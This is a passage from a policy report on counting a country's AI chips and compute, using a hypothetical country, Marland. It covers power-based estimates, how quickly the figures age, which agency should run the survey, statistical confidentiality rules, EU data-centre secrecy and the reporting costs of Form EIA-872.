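| At six sites found only in the register (3 MW) | −2,100 |
| At an estimated 18 sites on neither list (9 MW) | −6,200 |
| Unexplained | 2,000 |

The account nearly balances, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the result depends on estimates of the power each chip needs and the number of small sites. If an H100 needs 1,721 watts and there are only 32 small sites, about 17,000 chips are missing. If it needs 1,275 watts and there are 53 small sites, Marland appears to have about 15,000 more chips than it imported. These are extreme combinations, and a simulation like the one used for chip sales would give a narrower range. Still, a minister who read only the last line of the table could wrongly conclude that smuggling was negligible.

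The best way to narrow the range is to ask the operators of the 24 large sites how many chips they have, which would help more than any refinement of the power model. If they report 70,000 in total, officials need to convert power into chips only for the small sites, and the range shrinks to between 7,000 missing chips and 5,000 too many.

Combining the sources also helps Marland estimate the figure it most wants, the number of chips in operation. The power figures alone give a range of 69,000 to 101,000. But only 97,000 chips entered the country and 11,000 are in warehouses, so no more than 86,000 can be running, unless smugglers have also brought chips in. Marland can publish an estimate of 84,000 with a range of 69,000 to 86,000. For a country with less evidence, a minimum, like the one Federal Reserve staff used for China, is better than a guess at a central estimate.

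Officials can also estimate compute from demand. After ChinaTalk counted the chips that China had obtained, it published a separate estimate by Nick Corvino, based on how much compute the country's models need for training and for serving users. Marland could add up the chip-hours that its operators billed or used themselves. In the last quarter of 2026, 86,000 chips could supply at most 190 million chip-hours. A higher total would mean that the country has chips customs never recorded, but a lower total would prove little because chips are often idle.

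### How quickly the figures age

AI compute is growing so fast that an accurate figure can be badly out of date by the time officials publish it. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, which means it doubled every seven months. Its newer rate of 2.5-fold a year, a doubling every nine months, is the better guide to the present because it leaves out the surge of 2023, when growth was roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

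The correction for an old figure is 2 raised to the power of its age divided by the doubling time:

| Age of the figure | Too low by a factor of (doubling every 7 months) | Too low by a factor of (doubling every 9 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 18 months | 5.9 | 4.0 |

An 18-month-old figure is too low by a factor of about six at the older rate and by a factor of four at the current rate. Both rates are for sales. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace an 18-month-old stock figure would be too low by a factor of about five. A single country can grow much faster or slower than the world, so Marland should use its own import figures for the correction once it has a few years of them.

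Power figures go out of date more slowly than computing figures because newer chips do more computing per watt. According to Epoch AI, the record for the computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

An annual survey is therefore too slow on its own. If the first results of the planned American survey came out at the end of 2027, the figures for the end of 2026 would already be a year old, and they would be two years old by the time the next results replaced them.

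Marland can improve its estimate without surveying every site more often. Its 24 large sites have 102 of the estimated 122 MW, so a short quarterly form for them would cover more than four fifths of the country's AI power. Officials can leave the small sites to the annual survey, then compare the two lists again. Between surveys, they can add each month's chip imports to the total about three months later, to allow for installation.

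Early figures need clear labels. At the end of January 2026, Epoch AI's sales table listed about 180,000 Nvidia B300 chips for the fourth quarter of 2025. That figure covered less than four weeks of the quarter, because Nvidia's latest accounts ended on 26 October. The table marks the entry as incomplete, but someone who copied only the number could conclude that sales had collapsed. Marland should publish a provisional figure within weeks, revise it when late answers arrive, and keep the old versions so that users can see how large the revisions usually are.

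### Who should do the work

Four kinds of institution could plausibly keep the account. The ratings in the table are judgements, and they will differ between countries.

| Institution | Legal powers | Skills | Trust of respondents | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics office | Can usually compel businesses to answer | Surveys and company registers; little knowledge of AI chips | High | US Census Bureau |
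| Energy agency | Vary, and may need approval for each survey | Electricity and large sites; little knowledge of models | Fairly high | US Energy Information Administration (EIA) |
| Export-control agency | Strong: licences, record-keeping and penalties | Chips, ownership and smuggling; few statisticians | Low | US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) |
| AI institute | Often weak | Models and training runs; little experience of surveys | High among developers that cooperate | UK AI Security Institute |

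A statistics office has the most useful routine powers. The US Census Bureau is running three mandatory business surveys in 2026, according to a notice shared by Census State Data Centers (2026), a network that distributes census data. They are the Annual Integrated Economic Survey, the Annual Business Survey and the Business and Professional Classification Report. A government could add a few questions about chips to such a survey instead of setting up a new one. The staff would need technical help, though, because someone who doesn't know that a GB200 server contains 72 chips could easily accept an answer that is wrong by a factor of 72.

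An energy agency knows the sites and the utilities. *Information is Power* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), recounts how the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) grew out of an office that Congress created in 1976, during energy shortages, to develop expertise in energy analysis and forecasting. ARI wants the EIA to run mandatory reporting for data centres. Whether the EIA can require answers depends on the legal basis of each survey. The Department of Energy (2026) told Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter that the EIA was running its pilot studies under a general approval that requires answers to be voluntary. An energy agency may also have trouble justifying questions about who rents the chips, because this has little to do with electricity.

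BIS can require information as a condition of an export licence, and a company that lies risks losing permission to export. But this gives companies a reason to disclose as little as they can. An operator that has lost track of 500 chips might tell a statistical agency, but it would probably consult a lawyer before telling BIS. An export-control agency also deals mostly with companies that need licences, so its records would be a poor basis for a national total.

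The UK AI Security Institute employs people who understand training runs, and it has relied largely on developers' cooperation to get access to their models. This approach suits sensitive technical questions, but not a survey of landlords and cloud companies that have never dealt with the institute. To work as a statistics office, such a body would need far more staff as well as legal powers, and the EU's AI Office is already short of staff.

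For Marland, the statistics office is the best choice if the main purpose is planning. The energy agency can keep surveying the sites, and the AI institute can lend it staff who know the hardware. If the main purpose is early warning of powerful models, a statistics office is a bad choice, because the law normally stops it from acting on one company's answers or passing them to a regulator. The AI institute would then need its own legal power to ask the few largest developers and cloud providers directly.

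The same rule affects the search for Marland's 2,000 unexplained chips. The statistics office can tell the export-control agency how many are missing but not which operators' answers look odd. The agency can instead trace a random sample of serial numbers from import invoices, which it can obtain without the survey. If 2,000 of the 97,000 chips have left the country, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

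## Privacy, competitiveness and administrative cost

A complete account of Marland's AI chips would also show where the chips are, who rents them and what some of those customers plan to do next. Companies have good reasons to keep parts of this secret, but they may also claim confidentiality because it is an easy way to avoid a question. Officials can often tell the difference by asking whom a leak of a particular figure would harm, and how.

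### What needs protecting

| Information | Possible harm | Safeguard | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data of cloud users | Identity theft; exposure of a journalist or dissident | Providers keep the identity documents and report only large customers | Officials miss work spread over many small accounts |
| Customers' business secrets | A competitor learns of a new project | Providers report chip-hours per quarter, without code or data | Officials can't see what the customer is doing |
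| Developers' trade secrets | A rival copies a method or changes its plans | Only a few officials see the report; publication comes later | Outside researchers can't check recent figures |
| Locations of sensitive sites | Sabotage, spying, theft of model weights | Officials publish the region and withhold the address or tenant | Residents and researchers can't verify the totals |

Personal data is the easiest to protect because a tracking system needs little of it. A provider that runs know-your-customer checks may hold passport copies, home addresses and card numbers, but an official counting compute needs only a company number and a total of chip-hours. A high threshold also keeps nearly all private individuals out of the reports. The November rule on remote access starts at about 758 H100s, and renting that many for a year costs almost $13 million at the $1.95 an hour that Epoch AI assumed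 for Anthropic. But a customer who spreads the same work over fifty small accounts will be missing from the figures unless providers have to add up accounts that share an owner.

Chip-hours alone can reveal a business secret. If a drug company suddenly rents 2,000 chips, a competitor who saw the record could guess that it had started a large research project. Quarterly totals hide the starting date and most of the pattern of use, and they are detailed enough for a national account. A regulator looking for an undeclared training run needs more detail, such as whether thousands of chips ran together for weeks. It can ask providers for that detail about only a few customers.

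A developer's secrets become less useful to rivals over time. A rival that learned in March of a huge training run planned for April could bring forward its own release or bid for the same chips. Learning the size of a run that ended two years ago would help it much less. A government can therefore keep plans confidential and publish the size of each run after a delay, although outside researchers would then be checking figures that are badly out of date.

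Keeping a large site's location secret offers limited protection, because anyone can find a gigawatt campus in satellite images, and Epoch AI already lists 99 sites. A spy would learn more from the tenant's name, or from knowing which building holds a laboratory's unreleased weights. For large sites, it therefore makes more sense to publish the address and withhold the tenant's name than to do the reverse. This reasoning doesn't apply to small military sites, which the EU exempts from reporting altogether, so they are missing from its totals as well as its database.

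### Keeping the database safe

Collecting all these records in one database would let a thief learn which laboratories rent which chips with a single break-in, instead of having to break into several cloud companies. The 2024 American proposal for quarterly reports on training runs did little to reduce this risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it, yet its draft in the Federal Register (2024) had companies send their notifications by email.

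The CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, asked for a more secure method, details of the security protocols and an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests. It also wanted BIS to collect only essential data. Collecting less is the cheapest way to protect the data, because information the government does not hold cannot be stolen from it.

The EU has some experience running such a database. *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability*, a technical report on the first round of data-centre reporting, explains that the Commission keeps the data in its own cloud and lets each country see only its own. National databases use encryption and two-factor login, but they vary in how well they log changes, so officials in some countries might not notice tampering. Countries may keep the data for up to ten years, which is too long to leave names attached to a list of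 chips and tenants. Once officials have matched the records, they could replace the names with codes and store the key on a separate system. Correcting a wrong match would then take longer, but a thief who got only the main file would learn much less.

### A promise not to use the answers

The proposed American survey of data centres, Form EIA-872, would come under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018, according to Voltgrid News. An agency that collects data under this act promises respondents to use their answers only for statistics. Under *Title 44* of the U.S. Code, it may not disclose an identifiable answer for any other purpose unless the respondent gives informed consent and the agency's head approves. An official who deliberately breaks this rule commits a felony and faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

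Congress justified the promise on the practical grounds that statistics become less accurate and complete when the public trusts the promise less. Suppose Marland's statistics office passed one suspicious form to the export-control agency. The agency might recover a few hundred chips, but from then on operators would answer the statistics office as guardedly as they answer the enforcers. This is why statistical answers generally can't be reused for enforcement, even when the reason seems good.

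A statistical agency may still collect data for enforcement or other purposes, but it must tell the public so beforehand. Kinyon (2024), in *Best Practices and Challenges in Performing Disclosure Reviews*, counts 10 EIA surveys that the 2018 act protects in full. In almost 40 others, an exemption to the Freedom of Information Act protects selected answers. Officials may use those answers for non-statistical purposes. They can also let the protection expire after a set time, which the 2018 act doesn't allow. An expiry date would suit data on the size of old training runs.

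The 2024 proposal on training runs relied instead on the Defense Production Act. That act prohibits the government from publishing a company's answers unless the President decides that withholding them would harm national defence, but BIS intended to use the answers to guide government action. A government that wants early warning of dangerous models needs terms that let it act on the answers. If it wants a national total, the stricter promise will probably bring in better answers. Officials have to choose before they send out the first form, because they can't change the terms for answers they already hold.

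### A total that has to stay secret

Removing names isn't always enough to keep the promise, because readers can sometimes work out one company's answer from a total. Suppose five operators in Marland's northern region used this much electricity in a year:

| Operator | Electricity (GWh) |
|---|---|
| A | 800 |
| B | 60 |
| C | 25 |
| D | 10 |
| E | 5 |
| Total | 900 |

If the statistics office publishes the total, B can subtract its own 60 GWh and conclude that A used at most 840 GWh, which is only 5% above the true figure.

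Statisticians guard against this with dominance rules. A simple one withholds any total in which a single respondent has more than a fixed share, such as 60%. A has 89%, so the office could not publish the northern total. The EIA mainly uses a more exact test, the P% rule. If T is the total and C₁ and C₂ are the largest and second-largest contributions, the agency withholds T when:

T − C₁ − C₂ < P% of C₁

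The EIA keeps its value of P secret. With P at 10, the two sides for the northern region are:

900 − 800 − 60 = 40

10% × 800 = 80

Since 40 is less than 80, the office must withhold the total under this rule too.

Hiding one number is rarely enough. If the office also published 1,400 GWh for the south, 700 for the east and 3,000 for the whole country, anyone could find the hidden 900 for the north by subtraction. The office therefore has to hide another region, say the east. Readers can then work out only the combined total for the north and east, which is 1,600 GWh. A used half of that. When many tables share the same totals, choosing which numbers to hide is so difficult that the EIA relies on software.

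Statistics on AI infrastructure will often fail these tests. With P at 10, a region with an 824 MW campus such as Abilene's passes only if its other operators, excluding the second largest, have at least 82 MW between them. Twenty companies with one 2 MW site each would fall well short. The problem is worse for chip counts. Google owns nearly all TPUs, so even a national TPU total would come close to revealing Google's response.

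The EU has a weaker rule, which hides the figures for a country, type or size of data centre when fewer than three sites reported. Even this rule affects many figures, because five of the 21 countries with usable energy data had only one site reporting. But it counts sites, not owners, so three buildings owned by the same company would pass. Marland's northern region would pass too. The *Assessment* also gives an average PUE of 2.56 for Finnish data centres between 500 kW and 1 MW, although it notes that only two had reported.

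When a statistics office has to withhold a total, it can instead publish a range or a combined figure for several regions, though a combined figure loses the local detail for grid planners. It can also add random errors ("noise") to the answers before summing them. Kinyon warns that noise can hide real changes from one period to the next. This is a serious drawback in most industries, but a 10% error matters much less when the quantity has tripled in a year. The office can also ask the dominant company for consent to publish the total. Oracle would have little reason to refuse, because it has already told investors how much capacity it delivered at Abilene.

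Office staff can still use the withheld figures, and so can some outside researchers. The EIA has security agreements and protocols for giving outsiders access to confidential records. Under such an arrangement, a university team could estimate how AI capacity affects regional electricity demand, and the agency would check that the results didn't reveal confidential data before the team published them.

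### The dispute over Europe's secrecy clause

The EU withholds far more data than a dominance rule would require. Its 2024 regulation treats every figure for an individual data centre as confidential, whether or not disclosure would harm anyone. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traced the clause to Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. They had proposed identical wording, which the Commission adopted almost unchanged. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its plan.

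Ten legal scholars told the journalists that the clause might break the EU's transparency rules. They pointed in particular to the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. In May, 35 members of the European Parliament called the clause unlawful and asked the Commission to scrap it (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

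People close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that it feared operators would stop reporting if their figures were public. Only 36% of eligible data centres reported with the confidentiality clause in place, so secrecy has not secured compliance, though even fewer might have reported without it. Kristina Irion, an information-law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, favours deciding case by case what deserves protection. That would be slow with thousands of sites, and a fixed list of what to publish would be more practical. It could include a site's water use and PUE, for example, but not its tenants or chip counts.

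### The cost of Form EIA-872

The EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend 12,200 hours a year on the form, and values their time at $94.94 an hour:

12,200 hours × $94.94 = $1,158,268

12,200 hours ÷ 1,400 ≈ 8.7 hours each

$1,158,268 ÷ 1,400 ≈ $827 each

The table compares this with three other reporting duties. Form EIA-847 is a proposed annual survey of factory energy use, and the figures for it come from PolicyRisk's *EIA Rolls Out Annual Factory Energy Use Survey*.

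| Duty | Respondents | Hours each per year | Total hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form EIA-872, data centres (proposed) | 1,400 | 8.7 | 12,200 | $1,158,268 |
| Form EIA-847, factories (proposed) | 4,500 | 1.9 | 8,484 | $805,895 |
| US quarterly reports on AI training (2024 proposal) | up to 15 | 333 | 5,000 | about $475,000 at $94.94 an hour |
| EU data-centre reporting, first round | about 770 sites | from under 2 to over 8 | no figure | no figure |

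The training reports would have taken each company an officially estimated 333 hours a year, about 38 times as long as the data-centre form, but few companies would have had to file them. At the EIA's hourly rate, they would have cost each company about $32,000 a year. The CCIA objected that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work but gave no figure of its own. Even at ten times the official estimate, each company would have spent $320,000 a year, 0.002% of what OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025.

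The European reporting times come from a survey with only nine usable answers. About 40% of respondents took less than two hours and another 40% took more than eight. Almost half reported data for more than five data centres, so the time per site may have been much shorter.

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated compliance costs of €6,000 to €7,000 for each high-risk AI system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. These sums include the work of making the system meet the required standard, so they aren't comparable with the cost of filling in a form. The estimate also excludes the notice about training compute, because legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later.

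### What the estimates leave out

An agency can't reliably estimate the time needed to answer questions it hasn't written. Under the 2024 proposal, BIS would have sent its detailed questions only after companies had notified it of their activities. It could then have asked for clarification, due in seven days, and returned incomplete answers for correction within 14 days. The estimate of 5,000 hours was therefore largely a guess. Form EIA-872 has the same problem until the EIA publishes its questions. If the EIA adds questions about AI chips, landlords will have to contact their tenants, and the estimate of 8.7 hours will look too low.

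The first year also takes longer than later ones. In Europe, 86% of surveyed users reported technical faults, such as missing page elements and trouble logging back in. Of 71 people at a workshop on the scheme, three quarters found reporting difficult or fairly difficult. Data due in September 2024 were still arriving in June 2025.

The official figure for Form EIA-872 covers only the respondents. Government staff also have to build the system, find companies that haven't answered and query doubtful forms. In the EU's first round, about 23% of the reports contained implausible values, such as more operating hours than there are in a year. The same rate in the American survey would leave EIA staff with about 325 forms to query. If the agency needed ten people at $200,000 each, including overheads, they would cost more than the time of all 1,400 respondents. The CCIA made a similar point about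 BIS, whose staff would have had to review large amounts of information every quarter.

### Would reporting harm competitiveness?

Relocation would be the worst outcome, since a country would lose the data centre as well as the data. The survey costs far too little to cause it. A 1 MW site full of H100s holds over $17 million of chips at $25,000 each, and its operator would spend $827 on the survey. DIGITALEUROPE (2025) raises a more plausible concern, that if operators had to publish their total electricity use, some might move to cooler climates or build more, smaller sites to keep the published figure down.

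Europe offers the closest thing to a test of whether reporting duties drive investment away. Its large data centres have had to report since 2024, and Schmidt and Joyner still put expected investment in European data centres at €176 billion over the next five years. This is weak evidence, because investment might have been higher without the duty. Operators who objected to the duty could also ignore it, which was easier than moving abroad, and nearly two thirds of eligible sites didn't report.

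Rented compute is easier to move than a building, because a developer can use a provider in another country for its next training run. The clearest sign of such a move so far is SemiAnalysis's forecast that Chinese laboratories will shift training back to China in response to a rule restricting what they may rent. Such a restriction is a much stronger reason to leave than a reporting requirement. Developers also can't escape the EU AI Act by training elsewhere, since its duties apply to any model they put on the EU market.

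The survey could burden small firms more relative to their size. If the form takes as long for a 1 MW site as for a 100 MW one, the small operator spends a hundred times as much per megawatt on it. But a 1 MW site running at 70% of capacity uses about 6,100 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, which would cost about $490,000 at $80 per megawatt-hour. Completing the survey would cost less than 0.2% of that.

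Some small European operators appear to have reported voluntarily. The first round brought usable energy figures from 101 data centres below the EU's threshold of 500 kW. Of these, 57 were in Germany, where national law requires reports from 300 kW, and 44 were elsewhere. The *Assessment* suggests that volunteers may be more ambitious than average, so they are a poor guide to how a struggling firm would cope. The burden on small firms is hardly an issue for reports on training runs, because BIS expected its rule to cover no small firms.

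The remaining fear is that rivals will learn a company's plans. DigitalEurope argues that a site's electricity use would let competitors deduce its computing capacity and customer base. They could deduce the capacity only roughly, because the five sites compared earlier had between 480 and 1,240 H100e per megawatt. A rival who knew the power but not the chips could be wrong by a factor of 2.6. For a large site, rivals could already estimate the power from satellite images. Electricity use also doesn't reveal how many customers share a building. DigitalEurope's argument is stronger for medium-sized sites that nobody photographs, and strongest for capacity that a company hasn't announced.

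The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes the capacity and planned opening dates of individual power generators, but withholds what unregulated plants pay for their fuel. The owners still compete with one another and build new plants. A government could treat data centres similarly, publishing their power capacity and keeping prices, tenants and unannounced plans confidential. The risk of rivals learning sensitive information is a reason to limit publication and guard against leaks, but it does not justify withholding that information from the government.

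### The benefits claimed for better data

Most of the claimed benefits concern electricity bills. In October 2026 the US Department of Energy argued that regulators should be able to track whether large projects open, shrink, are delayed or are cancelled (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Regulators could then make the companies that requested the power pay for new power stations. Without such a record, households may pay for a plant that a utility built for a cancelled data centre. *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) argues that the public needs figures to check whether technology companies keep their promise to pay their fair share of utility costs.

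Better data could also free up grid capacity. SOMO's *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* cites research by the Dutch think tank Leitmotiv, which found that data centres in the Netherlands use about a third of the grid capacity they have reserved. SOMO campaigns against the power of large companies, and some of the unused capacity must be needed for peaks and growth. But if even a quarter of the unused capacity is surplus, grid operators could connect other customers without building new lines.

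Poor data already affects European policy. The Commission has proposed zones in which developers could build data centres faster. Officials said in replies published by SOMO (2026) that the impact assessment did not quantify possible effects on electricity prices because the necessary data was not verifiable enough. Legislators therefore have to decide on the zones without an official estimate of how they might affect bills.

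Nobody making these claims has put a dollar value on them, but small savings would be enough to cover the survey's cost. If a new gas-fired power station costs $2 million per megawatt, Form EIA-872 covers the cost of its respondents' time in any year that its data leads utilities to build one fewer unneeded megawatt. Including the cost of ten government staff raises the break-even point to about 1.6 megawatts.

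### Ways to lower the burden

A size threshold saves the most work for the least loss of information. About 35% of the sites with usable energy figures in the EU's first round had less than 1 MW of IT power. These sites had about 6% of the capacity, assuming that sites average the middle of their size band and that those in the top band have only the minimum of 10 MW. Raising the EU's threshold from 500 kW to the American 1 MW would exempt many operators and barely change the total. The Commission could still survey a sample of small sites every few years to check that their share hasn't grown.

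Operators above the threshold don't all need the same form. In its pilot studies, the EIA (2026) asked companies in different places different subsets of questions. It also plans to replace a factory survey of more than 250 questions with an annual one of about 60, sent to a smaller sample. European users wanted to carry over last year's answers when nothing had changed, which would suit items such as floor area and year of construction.

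Reporting less often is riskier. The CCIA wanted developers to report on training runs once or twice a year instead of every quarter. Even if developers also reported their plans, a developer that changed its plans the week after a half-yearly filing could finish a 90-day run before BIS heard of it. An annual report plus a brief notice before each large run would be a better compromise.

Common formats help when staff are retyping data their company already has. European users asked to be able to upload spreadsheets or have their software send the figures directly. Common definitions matter at least as much, since more than half of the nine users surveyed found the instructions unclear. Germany runs its own database, and DigitalEurope wants any such national system to exchange data automatically with the EU's.

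Operators would benefit most from filing one report for several agencies. DIGITALEUROPE (2024) has long asked for this, and the EU plans to do it in part. By August 2027, the EU's database is due to generate a public efficiency label for each data centre from figures the operator has already reported, according to the law firm Philip Lee. In the United States, the same large site could soon appear in Form EIA-872, Form 861, the PJM register and NERC's registry, according to 商傳媒's summary of the new rules. These agencies need much of the same information, including the site's address, operator and connected power.

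The 2018 confidentiality act limits how far American agencies can merge these reports. If an operator gives its address and power only on a statistical form, the EIA can't pass them to a regulator. The form would therefore need two clearly separate parts. The first would hold basic facts about the site, which operators would know from the start that regulators could see. The second would cover electricity use, chips and tenants, and only statisticians would see it. Utilities should still report their large customers separately, even though this duplicates some work, because a single shared list would remove the independent check that let Marland estimate how many sites nobody had reported.
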